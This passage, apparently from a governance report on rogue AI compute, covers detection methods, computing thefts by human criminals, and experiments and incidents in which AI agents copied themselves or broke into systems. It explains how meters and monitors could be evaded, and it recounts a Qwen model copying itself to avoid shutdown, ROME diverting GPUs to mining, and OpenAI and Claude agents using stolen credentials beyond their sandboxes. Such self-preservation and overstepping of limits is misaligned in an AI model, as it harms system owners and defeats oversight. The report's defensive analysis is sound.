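Meters outside the machine do about as well on undisguised work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power use caused by the weight update. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular pattern of training steps in the simulated power use of a whole facility. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

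It is uncertain how well any of this would work across a commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs. Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing system. But they warn that researchers had run most such jobs, using more uniform software than customers do. They add that a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report suspects to a regulator.

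Even a perfect training detector would miss a rogue AI that only copies itself, because running the copies is inference, just like running a commercial chatbot. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers what they intend to run and checking the answer against the measurements, but a rogue AI could truthfully answer "inference". Detecting training would help only if the AI tried to train a successor.

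### Looking for hidden work

A copy might also run on a hijacked server alongside the server owner's jobs. A power meter could in principle reveal the extra work, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work someone who controls the machine could hide from such a meter.

An energy meter can miss hidden work because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the meter shows only the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner's 100 units of work could plausibly use from 80 to 120 units of energy. Someone who did that work with 80 units of energy could use another 40 for hidden work without raising suspicion. If the hidden work also used 0.8 units of energy per unit of work, they could do 50 units of it undetected, provided the machine had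 time.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the kind of work the owner had declared. The limit can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they assumed that an inspector could impose several further restrictions, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. On a server with eight GPUs, that would still be about half a GPU's worth of computing, perhaps enough for a small model.

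These figures assume someone who can run the owner's work unusually efficiently to free up capacity for their own. An AI that had only broken into the server might not be able to do that, so a meter could work better against it. A meter hardly helps if the AI has rented the whole server, since nobody expects the server to be idle.

### Who controls the model

A rogue copy of GLM-5.2 on eight H200s performs the same kind of computation as a software company's copy, so chip readings don't show whether a responsible person controls it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers the somewhat easier task of spotting misuse that needs an exceptional amount of inference, and finds it uncertain whether a cloud provider would notice even this.

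The best evidence of a stolen private model would be its weights. Google Cloud's existing scan for cryptocurrency mining could serve as a template for finding them. Every 30 minutes, software outside the customer's virtual machine (a share of a physical server that works like a separate computer) examines the machine's memory. It compares hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the contents, with those of known mining programs and looks for characteristic patterns. An AI company could give providers hashes of its private weights without revealing the weights. No outside customer should have those weights, so a match would be strong evidence of a leak.

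Weights sit mostly in GPU memory, so the scan would have to reach there or find the file on disk. Exact fingerprints also stop matching if someone rounds the weights to fewer bits or trains them further. For an open-weight model, a match means little, because many honest customers run the same file. The scan also depends on the customer's consent. Google turns it on automatically for organizations with its premium security service, which could protect a company whose account an AI has stolen, but an AI with its own account has no reason to subscribe.

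Links between accounts, such as a shared card or IP address, can help a provider detect a rogue AI even without knowing which model is running. But the provider still has to find out whether twenty linked accounts belong to a rogue AI or to a company with twenty projects.

Traffic volume is weak evidence of copying, because legitimate customers also move files as large as a model's weights. Destinations may be better evidence, since encryption usually hides what a machine sends but not the address it sends it to. A GPU server that repeatedly contacts other cloud companies' signup pages is unusual but not necessarily rogue, because legitimate agents also rent machines, as AkashGuard did.

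Complaints from victims avoid most of these problems. The victim of a break-in reports the address the attack came from, and the provider looks up which account was using it. The provider doesn't need to inspect any customer's data, and it learns of actual harm, which is a better reason to act than a statistical anomaly. But the complaint comes after the harm, and only if the victim notices the break-in, which can take a long time, as it can with human intruders.

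### The ROME case

In one known case, a cloud firewall caught an AI agent misusing computers. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME to carry out tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), their paper on the work, describes an urgent early-morning meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

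The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs and found that the traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code. Without being prompted to, the agent had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one instance, opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The researchers then tightened its restrictions and changed its training, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

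Inference would have been much harder to notice than mining. Providers already look for known patterns in mining traffic because criminals mine on other people's machines. The agent's traffic also violated the training servers' security policy, whereas customers who rent a general-purpose server can usually contact almost any address. A rogue AI that only answered prompts on a rented GPU and paid its bill would not break any network rule.

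Even with such conspicuous traffic, the firewall didn't identify the agent as the source. The researchers traced the violations to the agent only because they had its logs, which a provider wouldn't have for a customer's AI.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Google's scan can't read disks that customers encrypt with keys they manage themselves. But an ordinary server holds a running program's data unencrypted in memory, where the provider could in principle read it, unless the customer uses confidential computing.

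*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how confidential computing works on a server with Intel processors. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the connections between the processor and the GPUs. The customer can then request an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that shows what is running. The GPU releases its keys for the session only after the attestation passes its checks. From then on, the provider can't read the weights, the prompts or the outputs.

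Google's memory scan doesn't work on confidential machines, but the provider can still see their bill, power use and network traffic. Banning confidential machines would hurt honest customers such as hospitals, so a provider could instead reserve confidential GPUs for customers whose identity it has verified.

Attestation might also help providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove one fact about their work without revealing anything else, although nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote. A provider could, for example, require proof that a machine runs an approved model. But if an open-weight model were approved, a rogue AI could run that model and supply a genuine proof.

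### What chips could report

Some researchers want chips to report what they are doing, so that nobody has to trust the operator. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little trustworthy data of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari list what is missing: readings that software can't alter, signatures that stop an operator from substituting other readings, and proof that the monitoring program is intact. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software did not yet exist.

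A provider that rents out virtual machines has less need for trusted reports, because it controls the software that the customer's software runs on. Trusted reports would matter more if an AI had taken over its developer's own machines and could falsify ordinary readings. They might then show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but they would not show who had given the instructions.

Chips could also be designed to run only approved models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this option for a world in which an international authority controls nearly all AI chips. They could block a stolen private model, which no scheme based on power or chip use can do. An approved open-weight model would still run, and so would any model on hardware outside the authority's control.

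### One rogue account in a million

Rogue accounts are presumably rare, so even a very accurate detector would mostly flag honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, one of which belongs to a rogue AI. Its detector gives the right result for 99.9% of rogue accounts and 99.9% of honest ones. It will almost certainly flag the rogue account, but it will also flag 0.1% of the 999,999 honest accounts, or about 1,000. The chance that a given flagged account is the rogue one is

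(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

With the 3% false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier, the provider would flag about 30,600 honest accounts.

A provider that automatically closed every flagged account would cut off about a thousand honest customers for each rogue AI, so reviewing the accounts first is more realistic. At half an hour per account, one employee could review a thousand in about three months. But if the detector ran every day and flagged a different random thousand each time, the provider would need more than 60 reviewers, and it would flag about 31% of honest customers at least once a year.

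The provider can reduce false alarms by checking fewer accounts. If only 10,000 of the million accounts rent GPUs, and the rogue AI has one of those, the same detector flags about ten honest customers. Requiring a second signal also helps. If that signal wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 1,000 false alarms fall to ten. In practice, the mistakes would often overlap. An honest startup that runs agents overnight and pays in stablecoins might look suspicious for several reasons.

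A provider could respond to a flag by asking the customer to confirm that someone is in charge of the machine, rather than by shutting it down. This would take an honest customer a few minutes. A detector that is too unreliable to justify closing accounts may still be good enough for choosing which customers to contact.

False alarms make up a larger share of flags when there are fewer rogue copies. If the AI had 1,000 of the million accounts, about half of all flags would be correct. A provider would therefore find an established population more easily than the first few copies, although stopping those early copies does the most good. A single complaint from a victim could partly offset this problem, because once the provider confirms one rogue account, it can check linked accounts instead of the whole million.

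## How much computing power human criminals have stolen

Human criminals have been getting past cloud providers' checks for years. Court records and internet measurements show roughly how much computing power they obtained and how long they kept it. These records provide an imperfect base rate for what a rogue AI might obtain despite the same controls.

Most of these criminals wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Mining computers race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Many miners join a pool, which divides each reward according to the work each machine did. Even a slow machine earns something this way, so a thief can profit from thousands of them. Security researchers call mining on other people's machines without permission "cryptojacking".

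### Mining on hijacked machines

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, analyzed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. They extracted the wallet addresses from the mining programs and looked up how much mining pools had paid each wallet. They found 2,235 campaigns, or groups of related malware, that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can still mine. The campaigns earned about 741,000 coins, or 4.4% of all Monero in circulation, worth roughly $58 million. The dollar figure is uncertain because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins.

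The typical campaign understates what a capable thief can do. Ten campaigns earned more than the other 2,225 combined, and one earned about $20 million and was still running in April 2019, nearly three years after it began. About 63% of campaigns lasted less than a year, but eight of the 15 most profitable stayed active for four years.

There is no sensible way to convert these figures into H100s. The victims' machines were mostly ordinary computers, and the money they earned depended on how many puzzles they solved, not on whether they could have run a language model.

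Cloud accounts give a thief better machines. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* describes a man who allegedly broke into more than 1,500 customer accounts, created over a million virtual machines and mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency. The operation began in 2021. The cloud provider reported it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, in January 2023, and police arrested the man a year later. The machines mined only about $2 each on average, so most of them must have been small or short-lived.

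### Unpaid bills and free trials

In the two best-documented cases of cloud fraud, the thief opened accounts and didn't pay. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024), Ho Jun Jia impersonated a co-founder of a video-game company and obtained US$5.4 million worth of computing from Amazon and Google between November 2017 and March 2018. He used it to mine 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether.

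Ho was briefly one of the largest users of Amazon's cloud by data volume, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. He persuaded providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. The victim's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. Amazon suspended the account in January 2018, after its emails about payment failed to reach the supposed customer. Police arrested Ho in September 2019, and he received a ten-year sentence.

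Charles Parks of Nebraska used a similar method from January to August 2021. He opened accounts at two providers under various names and company affiliations, took more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. When the providers asked about his odd data usage and unpaid balances, he deflected their questions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Police arrested him in April 2024, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

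In both cases, the thief got past a credit limit by talking to the provider. A language model could presumably invent a training company at least as convincingly as Parks did.

Thieves can also take a little computing power from each of many accounts. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* describes a group that opened more than 130,000 accounts on services with free or limited trials. At the group's peak in November 2022, its software created three to five accounts a minute. Unit 42 belongs to a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, but it bases the count on data from the group's own systems. Unit 42 traced the activity to August 2019, about three years before researchers uncovered the campaign.

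The limits on each account kept the losses down. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspected some others were larger. That amount would rent an H100 for a little over two days. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the average account yielded $10 worth of computing, the whole operation would have taken about $1.3 million worth. Little of that computing would have suited a large model, because free trials often exclude GPUs.

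### What the stolen money would rent

H100s did not exist when Ho and Parks were mining, so the simplest conversion uses money. It asks how many H100s the same sum would rent in 2026 for the same length of time:

H100s = value of the computing ÷ (daily rent × days)

The lower rent in the table's calculation is the $84 a day used earlier. The higher rent is Amazon's price of $47.76 an hour for eight H100s, or about $143 a day per H100.

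| Case | Value of the computing | Approximate duration | H100s it would rent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–2018 | $5.4 million | 150 days | 250 to 430 |
| Parks, 2021 | $3.5 million | 240 days | 100 to 170 |
| Ukrainian case, 2021–2024 | About $7 million | 1,000 days | 50 to 80 |

The Ukrainian row is the least certain. The authorities gave only the value of the coins, so the $7 million is accurate only if the suspect needed as much computing per dollar mined as Parks did.

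All three rows show what the thieves could have rented at 2026 prices, not what their machines could do at the time. Older chips did much less AI computing per dollar. If a dollar then bought a tenth as much computing as in 2026, Ho had the equivalent of 25 to 43 H100s and Parks had 10 to 17.

Even at the top of the range, the computing power Ho stole would amount to about 50 servers with eight chips each. That is enough for a rogue AI to grow well beyond its first copies, but only about 0.1% of the 460,904 H100s and related chips in the large clusters that Air Street Press tracks. Matching that total would take more than a thousand frauds of Ho's size at once.

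### Access to AI models at someone else's expense

Some criminals steal the use of AI models instead of machines, which the security vendor Sysdig calls "LLMjacking". They take credentials for someone's cloud account and send requests to the AI models there. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that some of them sell this access to people banned from AI services or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

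The widely quoted figures are calculations of potential losses. Sysdig's first estimate, $46,000 a day, was a worst case in which a thief used one of Anthropic's models up to the quota limit in several regions at once (Security Boulevard, *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models*, 2024). Sysdig later raised the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day. That sum would rent about 1,200 H100s at $84 a day each, but the thief would be using fewer chips because the price of a commercial model covers more than hardware.

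In a related practice that requires no stolen passwords, developers repackage free access to AI products so that other programs can use it. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this. One project turned a restaurant chain's customer-support chatbot into a backend for programming tools. The projects drew on 64 services. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

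About 93% of the projects dated from 2026. This suggests rapid growth but may exaggerate it, because the sample could not include older projects that their owners had deleted. Hou and colleagues counted projects and the routes they used, not the requests sent through them, so their study can't be used to estimate the computing power in H100s.

Neither kind of access gives a rogue AI a place to run its own weights, but either could help an AI that already has somewhere to run. A small model on a cheap machine could send its hardest problems to a much more capable commercial model, at least until the company noticed.

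### AI servers left open to strangers

Other machines can be used without a break-in. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, doesn't require a password by default, so anyone can use it if its owner makes it reachable from the internet. For the peer-reviewed study *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's standard IPv4 addresses for such servers every day for a year. They found 13,254 on an average day, with a low of around 10,500 in February 2025 and a peak of 16,821 that April.

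The full-year count was 152,137 addresses. An industry scan had reported more than 175,000 exposed servers, but a total collected over months is a poor estimate of how many a thief could use today.

The most common model on these servers had only 135 million parameters and took up 271 MB, so running it shows little about how powerful a server is. If one server in a hundred had an H100, which is only a guess, about 130 servers in the average day's population would have one.

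Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, but 6,619 appeared on at least 180. On a typical day, about 5.8% of the addresses disappeared and a similar number appeared. Some came back later, so the permanent loss was lower, at about 2.8% of the average population per day. Around 136,000 addresses were gone by the end of the year.

Little of this turnover came from owners improving their security. Xu and colleagues followed servers that ran versions with known flaws, and no more than 2.9% of them upgraded in place. Far more went offline. A rogue AI running on such machines would need to replace about 3% to 6% of its copies each day even if nobody was looking for it. The true loss may be smaller, because a machine's address can change while it stays online.

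### Botnets of household devices

Device botnets produce the largest figures for stolen computing power, and those figures are the easiest to misread. In 2016, criminals used the Mirai botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices to attack Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack knocked Amazon, GitHub and Reddit offline for many users, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

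Kimwolf was much larger than most botnets. Its operators started it in October 2025 using an older botnet, Aisuru, and it could infect devices inside home networks that a firewall would normally protect (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). It had infected more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, and more than two million devices by 20 January 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

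In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Most were devices such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals, who flooded websites with traffic and sometimes demanded payment to stop.

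The largest floods reached about 30 terabits per second. If all three million devices had taken part, each would have sent an average of only 10 megabits per second. A flood needs many internet connections but very little computing power from each device.

The same goes for a mining attack on 1.4 million routers mentioned in *SoK* (2021), a review of cryptojacking research. A typical home router can't hold even a small model, which takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits, so for running models those routers count as roughly zero H100s. Kimwolf's Android devices are more useful, since a group of TV boxes can run a model slowly, but two million of them provide far less computing power than two million GPUs.

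### What takedowns achieved

On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Other botnets then copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices. The March operation seized internet domains and virtual servers that the botnets used. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

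The Justice Department did not say how many of the three million devices had been cleaned. Seizing a command server stops the operator from sending commands but leaves the devices infected and perhaps vulnerable to another botnet.

Most takedowns have little effect after six weeks, according to an earlier finding cited in *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware distribution. The study adds that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild their botnet in a more resilient form. Competitors can also take over. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that after police seized a second wave of websites that sell flooding attacks, one major surviving service captured the market share of some of the seized ones.

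Steady cleanup may do more than occasional raids. Finland began dealing with infected machines earlier than other countries and had remained among the best performers for years, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), which assesses a Dutch program for internet providers. But infection rates were also falling in the other countries studied, so it is hard to tell how much any one program contributed. Engadget reports that providers also had great success against Mirai by notifying customers with infected devices and restricting their internet access.

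Monero's developers periodically change the puzzle that miners solve, and this may have been the most effective, if accidental, countermeasure against mining malware. Miners must update their software after each change. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that about 72% of campaigns did not continue past the change in April 2018, and only about 3% were still active after another two changes. Some would have stopped anyway, but many criminals evidently didn't or couldn't update the machines they had infected.

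### Rough rates of gain and loss

These cases give rough values for the acquisition and removal rates in the growth model. For Kimwolf, the net growth rate depends on how many devices it started with, which is uncertain. It took about 100 days to reach two million. If it started with 1,000 devices, it grew by an average of

ln(2,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 100 ≈ 7.6% per day

and doubled about every nine days. If Aisuru gave it 100,000 devices at the start, the average was 3% per day and the doubling time about 23 days. Growth was probably faster early on, before Kimwolf had used up the easiest targets.

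| Route | Gains | Losses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Large unpaid cloud accounts | Up to 430 H100s' worth, for one person | About 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Free-trial accounts | 4,300 to 7,200 accounts a day at the peak | Unknown |
| Exposed AI servers | 390 to 775 newly exposed addresses a day worldwide | About 3% to 6% |
| Household devices | 3% to 8% net growth per day (Kimwolf) | Already subtracted |

The loss rate for unpaid cloud accounts is based on an assumed lifetime of 70 to 240 days. Ho's Amazon account lasted roughly 70 days, and Parks's scheme lasted 240. If copies of an AI survived that long, each would only have to set up one successor in that time to keep the population from shrinking. Providers would have to find rogue copies much faster than they found Ho and Parks.

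Only the Kimwolf figure resembles the acquisition rate in the growth model, which counts new copies per existing copy. The machines Ho obtained did not help him get more, because he still had to deal with the providers himself. Every copy in an AI population could look for machines at once, so a human's total may be a poor guide to how fast that population would grow.

### How far the comparison holds

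Human thieves need to turn computing into money, and they lose much of its value when they do. Parks turned $3.5 million of stolen computing into less than $1 million of cryptocurrency. A rogue AI could use the computing directly, and it might keep going when a person would stop. Parks boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing his mining script and then "didn't work the rest of the year". Ho gambled with part of his proceeds, but an AI could have spent that money on more machines.

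An AI would probably also be better at maintaining the machines it took over. The change to Monero's puzzle hurt criminals who had infected thousands of computers and couldn't easily update them, but an AI copy running on each machine could update itself. Human malware authors also have to adapt their programs to each new type of device. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, told Engadget that AI might automate that work, though he doubted that Anthropic's recent experiments had convincingly shown this. He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders without creating a new kind of attack.

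Qureshi's point that nobody can jail an AI matters less once a theft is under way, because an arrest may come too late to stop it. Police caught Ho about 20 months after Amazon suspended his account and Parks about 32 months after his scheme ended, when their mining had long since stopped.

In other respects, a rogue AI has a harder task than a human thief. A mining program is small, works on almost any processor and can pause without losing much. A miner can also combine the work of a thousand weak machines. An AI model needs far more memory, large file transfers and, if it is spread over several machines, fast connections between them.

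Bailey thinks that an AI botnet might therefore install only a small program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. That would avoid most of the file transfers, but devices that depended on a few machines for instructions would be as vulnerable to a takedown as Kimwolf, because police could seize those machines. Complete copies with their own weights could keep running after losing contact with the rest of the network.

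Ho and Parks committed their cloud frauds before the GPU shortage of 2026. Providers with waiting lists have less reason to let a new customer run up a large unpaid bill, so thieves may now find it harder to get hundreds of GPUs than the table suggests. However, one modern GPU can run a capable model that would have needed many older chips.

The record is also a biased sample. Prosecutors tend to bring cases about large thefts, and a provider that closes a fraudulent account within an hour rarely makes the news, so the recorded cases overstate how long a typical theft lasts. They also omit thieves whom nobody noticed, who may have kept their machines longest. Xu and colleagues' scans avoid part of this problem because they didn't depend on anyone complaining, but they measured machines that a thief could have used, whether or not one did. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could trace earnings without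 a victim's report, but only for malware that a security company had already collected.

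## AI agents taking over machines in tests and in real incidents

Human thieves had to talk providers into giving them credit, or write software that took over other people's devices. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether an AI agent can set up a running copy of itself on another machine and, more recently, whether it can break into that machine first. So far, agents in these experiments have installed working copies, but on machines that researchers had made easy to take over. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems while their developers were testing them, but left no known copies there.

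### Copying with the login supplied

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai first tested two models for self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models ten attempts each to copy themselves. An attempt succeeded only if the new copy was running, answered a greeting and didn't depend on the original. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded seven times out of ten, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range PC, succeeded three times.

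None of the agents had to break in, because the prompt contained the login details for a small authorization service that gave each agent a container (a sealed-off share of a server) with one GPU. The original and the copy ran on the same physical server. The agent still had to find the right files, move them, notice that the list of required software was incomplete, and start the model.

Pan and colleagues based the login on Google's cloud, where a program with valid credentials can start a new machine. Their test is therefore a reasonable guide to what an AI could do with the credentials to someone's cloud account.

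In one extra trial, a Qwen model read that its operators were about to shut it down permanently and replace it with a newer version, and it copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to replicate, although its instructions to keep the system running during the upgrade came close to that.

### Breaking in and then copying

UK AISI's RepliBench tests the skills needed for replication separately, so it can't show whether a model can combine them. Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, including the break-in, in more than 1,000 trials described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The agent received the address of a machine that ran a small website with one planted flaw. The agent had to exploit the flaw, get the machine's login details, copy a model there and start it.

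The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows results for the first target. The middle columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task, while the last column counts them as failures.

| Agent | Model it installed | Took full control of the machine | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
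|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, so the difference between them is much too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's models also improved, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4, or 15% if refusals are counted.

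Claude's improvement came entirely from the steps after breaking in. Opus 4 already took control of the machine in every run, but it transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 runs but then usually failed to get the model working. Opus 4.6 could do the whole installation.

The 81% also applies only to the first copy. Opus leaves behind a weaker Qwen model, which then has to take over the next machine itself. In Palisade's chain tests, where each machine had a different flaw, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against the second machine and 6% against the third. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a longer chain outside the laboratory setup, spreading from a rented server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade gave it one prompt at the start and didn't intervene.

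Palisade also published a simulator that uses the measured success rates and copying times to estimate how fast copies would multiply. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that with Claude Opus and unlimited targets, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means doubling about every 53 minutes. If every copy needed two H100s, as Qwen3.5-122B did in the tests, another four hours at that pace would require more than the 460,904 H100s and related chips that Air Street Press counts in large clusters. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The simulator also seems to assume that each copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen.

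Palisade's targets were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no intrusion detection, and the websites stored the machine's login details where an intruder could find them, which Air and colleagues say real websites rarely do. The agents also didn't have to search for targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the lab is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

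Slow detection would make that obstacle less of a problem for an AI, because a copy would have plenty of time to find a machine for its successor. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to an industry report that Air and colleagues cite.

### A worm that runs on its victims' GPUs

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built one that uses an AI model to work out how to attack each machine it targets (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). In 15 week-long tests on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (62%).

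The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. The researchers wrote tools that copied and started the worm, and a library of advice that the system showed the model when relevant. Copies also shared any passwords they found. Even with all this help, only 44% of attempts to take full control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in its code. Different copies made up for these failures by repeatedly trying the difficult machines.

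Only five of the 33 machines represented GPU servers. A copy on any other machine had to send its questions to a model running elsewhere, so most of the copies would have stopped working if defenders had shut down every GPU server. No single machine was essential, as the paper notes, but finding a few GPU servers is easier than cleaning 20 assorted machines.

In the main runs, the worm didn't use its victims' GPUs. The team had only 30 GPUs for several parallel copies of the network, so a shared pool ran the model for all of them. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The finding that a worm can run on stolen computing power therefore combines two experiments, and the team didn't observe the whole process in one continuous run.

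As in Palisade's tests, every machine had at least one planted flaw and nobody was defending the network. Despite these advantages, the worm spread at a roughly constant pace at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. A network of 33 machines is too small to show how such a worm would spread across the internet, but the result gives reason to doubt that real copies would double every hour, as they do in Palisade's simulator.

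### What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026 to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents used these credentials and several flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's servers. They gained full control of at least one server and administrator-level access to a cluster. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

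The agents also used other companies' computing power. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Hugging Face described thousands of actions run from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" in a post quoted by Scientific American. But these outside machines only carried out the agents' commands, and the weights stayed with OpenAI.

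The lack of a copy is better evidence of the agents' purpose than of their ability. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). It was looking for answers to a test, and copying itself onto Hugging Face's servers wouldn't have supplied them. But the 41 servers may have been useless for running a large model, because they processed datasets, which doesn't require GPUs.

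In an earlier incident, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one agent used a stranger's credential to host a small program on Hugging Face's servers. The program only relayed web traffic, but the agent had obtained hosted computing in another person's name without having to pass an identity check or pay.

Outside investigators have checked the July events more thoroughly than the May ones. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). METR (2026) notes that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The account of the May events therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

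OpenAI was slow to act, even though it controlled the machines that ran the agents. It missed several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Hugging Face had already canceled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

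### Three break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

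| Incident | Access gained | Credentials taken | Computing power used | Independent copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May 2026 | Strangers' Hugging Face accounts | Six exposed user credentials | One small hosted program | None known |
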